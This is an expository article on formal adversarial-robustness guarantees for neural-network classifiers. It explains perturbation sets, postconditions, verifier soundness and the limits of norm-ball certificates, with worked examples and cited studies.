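# Adversarial robustness guarantees: perturbation sets, postconditions and what a proof establishes

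## What an adversarial defence guarantee states

An adversarial defence guarantee is a mathematical statement that a machine-learning model's output meets a given condition for every member of a set of altered versions of one input, which an attacker could produce. In the most studied case, the model classifies images, the alterations are too small for a person to notice, and the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. A proof of the statement for a particular input is called a certificate.

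### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, given as a list of numbers, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier computes a score for each class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin over another class is the predicted class's score minus that class's score.

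Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute their scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and usually passes them through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights are constants, and the network is a mathematical function f from lists of numbers to lists of scores. Proofs about f are possible because anyone who has the weights can write down every step of the computation, even if f is very large and hard to interpret.

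An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The idea is older than deep learning. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace it to spam filtering, where senders manipulated their messages to evade the filter. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions a lightly vandalised stop sign that a self-driving car can miss, and malware that its author has altered slightly to avoid detection.

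A norm makes "very slightly" precise by measuring the size of a list of changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. All inputs within distance ε of x form a ball of radius ε around x. Under the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, because each number may change by up to ε independently of the others. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps out of 255.

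### The general formula

The guarantee now fits on one line:

**for every x' in B(x), Q(f(x')) holds**

The model is f. The perturbation set B(x) contains every input that we assume the attacker can produce from x. It may be a norm ball, but it may also contain rotated images or misspelled sentences. The postcondition Q is the condition that the output must meet, such as "the score for *dog* is the highest".

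By design, the formula does not specify how the attacker searches for x'. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe ordinary defences as best responses to particular attacks, which tend to fail when somebody finds an attack that their designers had not considered. A guarantee applies only inside B(x), but there it rules out a whole family of attacks, including those nobody has invented yet. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that it also covers accidental changes such as sensor failure.

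A defence guarantee has the same form as a claim that a program is correct. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer, and Hoare logic later gave such claims a standard structure, with a precondition on the inputs, a program, and a postcondition on the result. *Verification of Deep Learning Models* (Yang and Rinard) gives the example of a square-root routine. Its precondition is x ≥ 0, and its postcondition is that the returned value is non-negative and that its square lies within a small relative error of x. For a defence guarantee the program is f and the precondition is "x' is in B(x)", so the precondition contains the assumptions about the attacker's power. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses the same structure for tampering with the training data, where the precondition specifies the permitted changes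 to the dataset.

Unlike a square root, a picture of a dog has no definition that a programmer can write down, which is why people train networks to recognise one. Albarghouthi argues that a full specification of correct behaviour is therefore out of reach, so people specify some desirable properties instead. Robustness is the most popular of these because it makes sense for almost any task. It requires only that the output be stable near x, and, as Yang and Rinard stress, a stable output need not be correct.

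### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two scores:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1)
- y1 = h1 + 0.8
- y2 = h2

The base input is (0, 0). The perturbation set B is the square in which both coordinates lie between −ε and ε, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The postcondition is y1 > y2, meaning that class 1 wins. A few evaluations:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 | Margin y1 − y2 |
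|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (2, −2) | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | −0.2 |

If ε = 2, the guarantee is false because the square contains the point (2, −2), where class 2 has the highest score. The guarantee is also false for every larger square, since each one still contains that point.

Suppose ε = 1. The first three points in the table lie in the square, and class 1 wins at all of them, with a smallest margin of 0.3. We can't tell from the table whether the guarantee is true, because the square contains infinitely many other points and class 1 might not win at all of them.

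### Why a failed attack is not a proof

A claim about every x' in B(x) is false as soon as one x' breaks it. Such an x' is a counterexample. To prove the claim is to show that no counterexample exists, or in other words that the following pair of requirements has no solution:

**x' is in B(x), and Q(f(x')) fails**

For the small network with ε = 1, this means showing that no x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 give y1 ≤ y2. A tie counts as a failure because the postcondition requires y1 > y2. With ten classes, Q consists of nine inequalities that must all hold, so its negation holds, and the attack succeeds, if any one of them fails.

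Verification software works directly on the negated form, which causes some confusion. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the input file in this yearly contest describes a counterexample. "Satisfiable" therefore means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved. Notation also varies. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) poses the problem as a search for an input that satisfies both P and Q, so its Q describes the undesired outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complained in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users had to do the negation by hand in VNN-LIB, a file format that had no formally defined meaning and needed a couple of thousand lines for a one-line robustness property.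 *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) has since given the format a formal syntax and semantics, checked in a theorem prover. These details matter because a correct proof of a wrongly negated property does not establish the intended guarantee.

An attack algorithm searches by trial for an input that meets the same two requirements. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at or near x and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input increases the loss on the correct label fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the prediction changes, the attack has refuted the guarantee, but if it never changes, a counterexample may still exist that the search missed.

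In 2018, searches for adversarial examples very often missed them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network and its weights. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, so gradient-based attacks had no useful gradient to follow.

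One design put a cleaning step g in front of the classifier, giving f(g(x)), where g had no usable derivative. Since g is supposed to return nearly the same image, the attackers ran it as normal when computing the output but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. With this and two related techniques, they circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially, using only perturbations within the sets the defenders had chosen. Four of the seven, tested without extra adversarial training (training on attacked images), dropped to 0% accuracy.

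The best-performing of the nine defences was a version of adversarial training that did not rely on such a gradient trick. Under attack, it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at radius 0.031, which is about 8/255. This figure is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack at that radius, because a better attack could only lower it. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly note that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the decision, while a guarantee gives a lower bound.

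*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later evaluation of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. Attacks adapted to each defence broke all thirteen. A failed attack is still evidence of robustness, and stronger evidence when the attacker knew the defence and tried hard to beat it. But its strength depends on how good the search was, and the 2018 results show that competent people can badly misjudge this.

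Stored images use whole-number pixel values, so the number of possible x' is finite, but it is far too large for any computer to check them all. At radius 8/255, each value can rise or fall by up to 8 steps or stay the same, which gives 17 options. With 3,072 values, the ball holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780 ("up to" because a value near black or white has less room to move). Even a radius of one step allows up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466. A proof therefore has to cover all the possible inputs in one argument, whether their number is finite or infinite.

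### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a guarantee. It takes the model, the perturbation set and the postcondition, and returns "proved", "refuted" (normally with the counterexample) or "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes these results as 1, −1 and 0. "Unknown" reflects a limit of the tool or the time it was given, so the model may still be robust.

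*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete, though its certificates give no assurance. Soundness comes first for security, because an unsound verifier can certify an input whose perturbation set contains a counterexample.

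Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but the range may be too wide to prove a property that is true. FAME (2026) describes this case, in which the tool returns "don't know". Complete verifiers exist for common kinds of network, but the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and it also returns "unknown" when it hits its time limit.

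Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce its counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on it once. A "proved" verdict can't be checked this quickly, and the organisers generally did not know the true answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test cases that the developers of the α,β-CROWN verifier built to catch wrong "proved" verdicts. They planted counterexamples in some of the cases, in places where projected gradient descent has trouble finding them. A tool that returns "proved" on one of those cases is unsound.

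### Local and global robustness

The guarantee described so far is local robustness, which concerns a single input x. A certificate for one photograph covers that photograph and its neighbours, and the next photograph needs its own certificate. Global robustness applies to all inputs at once and requires the classifier to put any two inputs within ε of each other in the same class.

No useful classifier on a continuous input space can meet the global requirement if it is taken literally. A classifier that outputs two or more classes has a boundary between them, and points on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. In the small network, the input (2, −1.5) gives y1 = 2.05 and y2 = 2, while (2, −1.7), which is 0.2 away, gives y1 = 1.95 and y2 = 2, so the class changes.

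Researchers have weakened the definition to avoid this problem. Cullen and colleagues let the classifier abstain and count an abstention as agreeing with any output. The classifier can then abstain in a strip along each boundary that is wide enough to keep the classes ε apart. Another version requires stability only where the network's confidence in its output is high enough.

Global properties are also harder to check, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs and the verifier has to analyse two runs of the network together. For this reason, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as a separate kind of specification that the local form cannot express. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which proposes a faster method for the confidence-based version, reports that earlier global verifiers handle networks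 of at most tens of neurons, while local tools handle thousands. The local figure looks low, if anything, since Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) cite a competition network with about 13 million activations in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. Most existing methods therefore verify local robustness, one input at a time.

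## Choosing the perturbation set

A proof covers only the inputs in the perturbation set B(x), so how useful the guarantee is depends largely on the choice of B(x). The set should contain the inputs a real attacker could produce from x, but leave out those whose correct label differs from that of x. If x is a picture of a dog and B(x) includes a version with a cat painted in the dog's place, the guarantee would require the classifier to label the cat "dog". The set also needs a mathematical form that a verifier can handle.

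It is hard to define a perturbation set that includes the changes an attacker could make, excludes pictures of other things, and can be written as a formula. The set of all pictures in which a person would still see the same dog has roughly the right contents, but nobody can write it as a formula, and a program that could decide which pictures belong to it would already have solved the recognition problem. A small ℓ∞ box can be defined in one line, and the changes it allows are nearly invisible, but it leaves out almost everything a vandal could do with a sticker. A box wide enough to include the sticker would also include pictures of other things.

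### Norm balls

Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, researchers often use the ℓ0 ball, which contains every x' with x'ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most k values i. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many values have changed and ignores by how much. The values usually also have to stay between 0 and 1, so that x' is still an image. Here is how each norm measures some changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ0 size |
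|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 3,072 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| A 5 by 5 patch turns from black to white | 1 | 8.66 | 75 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, shift by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 limits the total squared change to the image. The attacker can change one value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values equally by 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps, but no value by more than that.

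Neither ball contains the other, so a certificate for one implies only a much weaker certificate in the other norm. A proof over the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 also covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2.3/255, and a proof over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 also covers an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.031.

The shape of the ball determines how far many tiny changes can add up. If every weight in a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs is 0.01, an attacker can move the sum by up to 0.96 within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, by up to 0.28 within the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, and by up to 0.01 if only one value may change. Ignoring the limits at black and white, the largest change to a sum with weights wᵢ is ε·Σ|wᵢ| for the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε and ε·√(Σwᵢ²) for the ℓ2 ball. Networks consist largely of weighted sums, so these simple formulas are a big part of the appeal of norm balls.

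The stripes in the last row show a weakness of all these norms. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a one-pixel shift looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any ℓp norm for most images. For the stripes it is the largest possible change, and an ℓ∞ ball that contains the shifted picture has radius 1, so it contains every possible image.

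### Patches, rotations and structured changes

For a sticker on a road sign, the natural set is a patch. The attacker picks one small region L, paints anything at all inside it, and can't touch the rest:

**B(x) = {x' : for some allowed region L, x'ᵢ = xᵢ outside L and 0 ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ 1 inside L}**

A 5 by 5 patch fits on a 32 by 32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The perturbation set is a union of 784 boxes, and a verifier could in principle check each box separately. If the attacker could repaint any 25 pixels instead, there would be about 10^50 possible choices of pixels. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports models with certified robustness to patches and accuracy on unaltered images comparable to that of ordinary models, at 2 to 5 times the running time of a standard network.

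Rotations, shifts and changes of brightness have very few parameters. Write φ(x, α) for the image that results when someone applies the change to x with setting α. Then

**B(x) = {φ(x, α) : α in S}**

For rotations of up to 10 degrees, α is the angle and S is the interval from −10 to 10. The angle alone determines all of the rotated image's thousands of values, so B(x) is a curve in the space of images.

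Small details of φ matter to the proof. *TSS* (2020), which certifies sets of this kind by a statistical method, treats a shift as a pair of numbers rounded to whole pixels. Its proof for shifts works only if two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. This holds when the empty edge is filled by reflection, as in *TSS*, but not when it is filled with black, because pixels that leave the frame are then lost. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to changes that do not combine this way, such as pixelation and most kinds of blur, and reports lower certified accuracy for them.

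Some sets encode how changes to different pixels are related. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, list several, including Wasserstein balls, functional perturbations and word substitutions in text. A Wasserstein ball limits how much brightness the attacker moves and how far, so sliding a bright dot sideways by one pixel counts as a small change. A functional perturbation applies the same function h to every pixel, giving x'ᵢ = h(xᵢ), so pixels that had the same colour still match. If h changes no value by more than ε, the resulting set is a small part of the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε and excludes the speckled noise that makes up most of that ball.

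### Enclosing a camera move in a box

Many verifiers expect a box, and a curve is not a box. One remedy is to enclose the curve. For each pixel value, find the lowest and the highest number it takes as α runs over S:

**lᵢ = min φ(x, α)ᵢ and uᵢ = max φ(x, α)ᵢ, over all α in S**

The verifier then works on the box of all x' with lᵢ ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ uᵢ. This is sound because every image on the curve lies in the box, so a postcondition that holds throughout the box also holds along the curve. But the box is much bigger than the curve, because pixels can vary independently in the box, while those on the curve all depend on the same α.

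In the two-input network from the previous section, a guarantee can hold for the attacker's actual perturbations but fail for the box that encloses them. Suppose the attacker can only change the brightness, which adds the same α to both inputs, with α between −2 and 2. Starting from (0, 0), the attacker can reach the points (α, α). The margin there is 0.8 + 0.5α when α is positive and 0.8 otherwise, so class 1 always wins and the guarantee is true. But each input ranges from −2 to 2, so the enclosing box is the square with ε = 2, which contains (2, −2), where class 2 wins. A verifier would correctly return "refuted" for the box, with a counterexample in which one input got brighter and the other darker, which a brightness change cannot produce.

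The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition uses such boxes for camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues describe networks that assign one of 20 labels to indoor scenes, with a camera that either slides along one axis or turns about another. A dense point cloud, a three-dimensional scan of the room, supplies the view from each camera position. The verifier receives lower and upper bounds for each of the 3 × 32 × 56 = 5,376 input values. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the benchmark in the same form.

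Both reports give example radii of 1e-5 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 2.5e-4 degrees. Turning the camera by 2.5e-4 degrees shifts its aim on a wall three metres away by about 0.013 mm. Any real robot moves its camera far more than this, so these certificates test verifiers but provide little evidence about a robot's safety. The enclosure is probably part of the reason the radii are so small. As the radii grow, the intervals widen and more of the box consists of pictures that no camera could take.

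Soundness also requires that lᵢ and uᵢ be bounds over all of S. If they are only the extremes from images rendered at a hundred camera positions, a pixel may go outside that range between two positions, and the box then misses images the camera can produce. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change, solves this problem. If a pixel can change by at most K per unit of α, and the sampled positions are h apart and include both ends of S, then every position is within h/2 of a sampled one, so widening the interval by K·h/2 at each end is enough.

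*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) develops this idea for moving cameras. A homography is the map between two views of the same flat surface. The paper derives an exact formula that gives the pixel values from the camera's position and angle, then computes linear bounds on each pixel. A bound of the form a·α + b is better than a constant because all the pixels still share the same α. In the brightness example, linear bounds would be exact and exclude (2, −2). In a practical test on a runway classifier, the method exposed vulnerabilities to camera motion.

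### Sets learned from examples

For fog or a change of lighting, nobody has a simple formula φ to start from. Wong and Kolter learn one from pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original x and an altered version x̃. They train a generator g, a neural network that takes x and a list of numbers z and produces an altered x. The set is then

**B(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}**

This set is the image under g of a norm ball of z values, so methods made for norm balls still apply if we treat g and the classifier as a single function of z.

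Wong and Kolter propose two measures of the quality of such a set. The set has the "necessary subset" property for a pair (x, x̃), with error δ, if some x' in B(x) lies within distance δ of the real x̃. It has the "sufficient likelihood" property if random draws of z give the real x̃ a high enough probability. Their generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns to rebuild x̃ from x and a compressed code while keeping the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. They prove that both properties hold if training brings the autoencoder's loss low enough, but concede in a footnote that such networks may not reach the theoretical limit in practice.

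One perturbation set was built from 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, including fog, blur and pixelation. A classifier trained on the worst cases that an attack found in this set had 66.1% accuracy under attack at the middle of three radii, compared with 37.2% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted images and 17.8% for one with ordinary training. Another set, for lighting, was built from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. At the largest radius, the same kind of training raised accuracy under attack at labelling materials from 27.1% to 35.4%. These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. The paper also produces certificates by a statistical method.

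A certificate over a learned set covers only the images that g can produce, and images of real fog are only close to those. The average approximation error for the corruptions was 0.005. The paper gives mean squared error as an example of a distance. If the 0.005 is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical gap of about 18/255 per value, more than twice the usual ℓ∞ radius.

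A perturbation set can also be too large and still satisfy the necessary subset property, since the set of all images satisfies it with no error. Sufficient likelihood gives some protection, because a set that spreads its probability over all images assigns little to the real alterations. But neither property requires that the right answer stay the same across the set.

### Perturbing the training data

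An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to touch the input. Lorenz and colleagues handle this case in *MIBP-Cert* by replacing B(x) with a family of datasets:

**𝒟 = {D' : C(D, D') holds}**

The perturbation set 𝒟 contains every dataset D' that differs from the original dataset D only in ways that the constraints in C allow. The constraints can limit the change to each example, cap the number of changed values, allow a value to rise but not fall, or forbid changes to any example of one class. The postcondition is that a network trained on any D' in 𝒟, with the same starting weights and training algorithm, classifies a given test input correctly. D' must have the same number of examples as D, so the definition doesn't cover an attacker who adds records.

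The proof again encloses a complicated set in intervals, but this time the intervals contain the network's weights. After each training step, the method solves two optimisation problems per weight to find the lowest and highest values the weight could have under any permitted D'. It then carries these intervals into the next step. Within a step, it keeps the exact relations between quantities. In the paper's small worked example, this puts the network's output between −4 and 0, while simple interval arithmetic puts it between −4 and 2. If every combination of weights in the final intervals gives the test input the same class, no permitted tampering could have changed that prediction. Otherwise, the method abstains.

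Lorenz and colleagues applied this to a health survey with 714 responses from adults over 50. Some people had declined to answer questions about their mental health. When the constraints let each missing answer to these questions take any valid value, 98.6% of the test predictions were still certifiable. Doing the same for missing answers across all 14 questions reduced the share to 95.8%. To model people who describe their mental health too favourably, the constraints let each answer except the worst be either as reported or one level worse, and 91.5% of the predictions remained certifiable.

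An ordinary norm ball can't express "this answer or the next worse one", so a perturbation set that can is considerably more realistic. But the classifier was right on only 56.3% of test cases even when the data were taken at face value. Certified accuracy in the over-reporting case was 50.7%, so more than two in five of the certified predictions were wrong.

The method also requires a lot of computation. In the first two training steps of one test, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 examples and a radius of 0.01, but 174,552 branches with batches of 100 and a radius of 0.1. All the experiments used small datasets.

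### When the set is too large

A perturbation set that is too large contains inputs whose correct answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that published guarantees had this problem. They call an altered input an invariance adversarial example if people now see a different class in it but the classifier's output stays the same. They call the usual kind, where the output changes but people see the same class, a sensitivity adversarial example.

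Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a clear member of another class. For most norms and images, some harmless change, such as a shift, is larger than ε*(x), so every choice of radius leads to one of two errors. If the radius is below ε*(x), the guarantee leaves out the harmless change, and the classifier may fail on it. If the radius is above ε*(x), the guarantee forces the classifier to be wrong on the image whose class has changed.

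A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Then anyone could classify perfectly by keeping one example of each class and giving a new image the label of the nearest example.

The experiment used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, an attacker can fade white strokes from 1 to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4 on the black background, nearly as bright as the faded strokes. For each of 100 random test digits, an automated procedure searched for a similar-looking training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test digit's pixel values towards those of the training digit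 as far as the radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new digit.

| Images | Share on which people agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Automated, radius 0.3 | 21% |
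| By hand, radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, radius 0.4 | 88% |

They ran these images through a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a proof of at least 87% accuracy at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated images, the classifier's output matched the original label 96% of the time but the digit people saw only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The perturbation set was wrong, because at this radius it contains many pictures of other digits.

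A classifier can make such errors and still do well on the MNIST test set because the digits are centred, straightened and cleaned, which leaves few ambiguous shapes. Simple clues therefore work better than they should. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect this count, but nobody would recognise an 8 that way.

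This result is for a radius of 0.4, about 13 times the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10, and it may not extend to that smaller radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10 and that changes of 32/255 can move an image from one class towards another, but they give no such evidence for 8/255.

But they also found that MNIST classifiers trained to resist changes below 0.1 already did worse than an undefended classifier on larger changes that alter the image's class. Training on a well-chosen small set can therefore still make a classifier worse outside that set. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced the problem, although classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

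### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues object instead that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a norm ball. In nearly all of the more than fifty defence papers they reviewed, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within an ℓp ball. Real attackers work under other limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match needs the fight to remain watchable, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer needs the advertisement to get through but can write the message from scratch, so there is no original x for a set B(x) to surround. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Even the standard example of making a self-driving car miss a stop sign is weak, because an attacker can knock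 the sign over or cover it with a bag.

They tested the point on the leading MNIST defence of the time, which aimed to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and had withstood many attacks within that limit. Their attack altered only background pixels away from the strokes, so the digit stayed clearly visible, but accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image in a random direction and needed a median of 6 tries to cause an error.

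They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they increase the error rate on unaltered images. They reproduce an analysis that compares an undefended classifier with one trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes. The defended classifier is the better choice only if attackers who make exactly that kind of change are present at least 7.1% of the time.

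Gilmer and colleagues do see some use for norm balls. Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, and others had originally proposed them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The 2018 paper concludes that the solutions had not carried over. Norm balls also remove the need to label each perturbed input x', because within a small enough ball the correct label for x' is the same as for x. A verifier needs the labels to be fixed in this way because people can't label 10^1466 images.

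The best case for norm balls is as a minimum test.

If changing each pixel by at most one step out of 255 flips the output, the classifier is wrong about a picture that nobody could tell from the original. That is a defect even if real attackers would use other methods, though passing the test rules out only this kind of defect. The argument requires a radius small enough that the right answer can't change, so it doesn't support the MNIST guarantees at 0.4. Passing also has a drawback if the model makes more errors on ordinary inputs as a result.

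Sometimes a norm does match what attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism a line of work on spam filters that limits the number of changed values (an ℓ0 set), because that work gives a realistic reason for the limit. They advise starting from a real system and asking what its attackers can change. The over-reporting constraint in the health survey came from similar reasoning, since it started as a known habit of survey respondents and was then written as a formula.

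## Choosing the postcondition

The other half of a guarantee is the postcondition. It usually requires the predicted class to stay the same, but "the same" can mean two things. Here, class(y) denotes the class with the highest score in an output y.

**Same label: for every x' in B(x), class(f(x')) = class(f(x))**

**Correct label: for every x' in B(x), class(f(x')) = c, where c is the true class of x**

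If a classifier labels a photograph x of a dog "cat" and gives every nearby photograph the same label, the same-label guarantee is true, but the correct-label guarantee is false because x itself is a counterexample.

A constant classifier, which outputs the same class for every input, meets the same-label postcondition at every input and every radius, but it is useless. Of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, 1,135 are ones, so a classifier that always outputs "1" has a same-label guarantee for all 10,000 and a correct-label guarantee for only 11.35%. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which the classifier is both correct and certified.

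The correct-label version needs a trusted label for each image. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the neural-network specification language Vehicle, takes the labels from the dataset and checks each image separately. A running system can check only the same-label version on a new image, because nobody has labelled that image yet.

### Margins, rankings and confidence

The same-label postcondition looks only at which score is highest. Other postconditions also look at the size of the lead, at the runners-up, or at the network's confidence, which is a share computed from the scores by the softmax function:

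**conf(y, t) = e^(y_t) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_m))**

Here m is the number of classes, and the confidences of all the classes add up to 100%. Write y for the output on x, y' for the output on x', and c for class(y). Each of the following must hold for every x' in B(x):

- Margin: y'_c − y'_j ≥ κ for every other class j.
- Top-k: the k classes with the highest scores are the same set in y' as in y.
- Relaxed robustness: class(y') = c, or conf(y', class(y')) < τ.
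- Strong robustness: if conf(y, c) ≥ τ₁, then class(y') = c and conf(y', c) > τ₂.

Suppose a digit classifier gives an image the scores 5 for "7", 4 for "9" and 0 for "1", so its confidence in "7" is 73%. The table shows five outputs the classifier might give for an altered version of the image, with κ = 0.5, k = 2, τ = 80%, τ₁ = 70% and τ₂ = 50%.

| Scores for 7, 9, 1 | Top class | Same label | Margin | Top-2 | Relaxed | Strong |
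|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, 4.0, 0 | 7 (52%) | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 3.0, 2.4, 2.3 | 7 (49%) | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 5, 0, 4 | 7 (73%) | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| 4, 4.5, 0 | 9 (62%) | fails | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| 1, 6, 0 | 9 (99%) | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails |

In the top-2 column, a wrong answer at 99% confidence passes because "7" and "9" are still the two leading classes, while an output with the right label and undiminished confidence fails because "1" has overtaken "9" in second place. Top-k robustness is therefore not a weaker form of the same-label condition. A relaxed version, which is weaker, requires the leading sets to match for at least one k up to a limit K. Any output that meets the same-label condition also passes this version, because the same-label condition is the case k = 1. A variant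 called affinity robustness also requires the matching set to lie inside a group of classes that an expert has listed as similar, such as aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks.

Afzal and colleagues give examples from CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255. In one, a network labels a horse correctly with 86% confidence but labels the altered image "deer" with 24% confidence. This error does not violate relaxed robustness with an 80% threshold, and the verifier proved that no error above the threshold exists for that image. In another, the network's confidence in "ship" falls from 96% to 22% while the label stays the same, which violates only strong robustness.

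For the small network from the first section, the same-label guarantee is false on the square with ε = 2, because class 2 wins at (2, −2) by 0.2. With two classes, a lead of 0.2 gives a confidence of 55%. Class 2 never leads by more than this in the square, because x2 is at least −2, so h1 is at least x1 − 1 and the margin y1 − y2 can't fall below −0.2. Relaxed robustness with a threshold of 60% therefore holds on the whole square.

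All these thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by ten leaves every label unchanged, but it makes every margin ten times larger and moves most confidences close to 100%. A required margin of 0.5 therefore means little unless we know how large the network's margins usually are. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* sets a minimum for the raw score of the class. This condition has an additional weakness, because adding the same constant to all the scores can change whether it holds without changing the label or any margin or confidence.

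### Replacing softmax with a score gap

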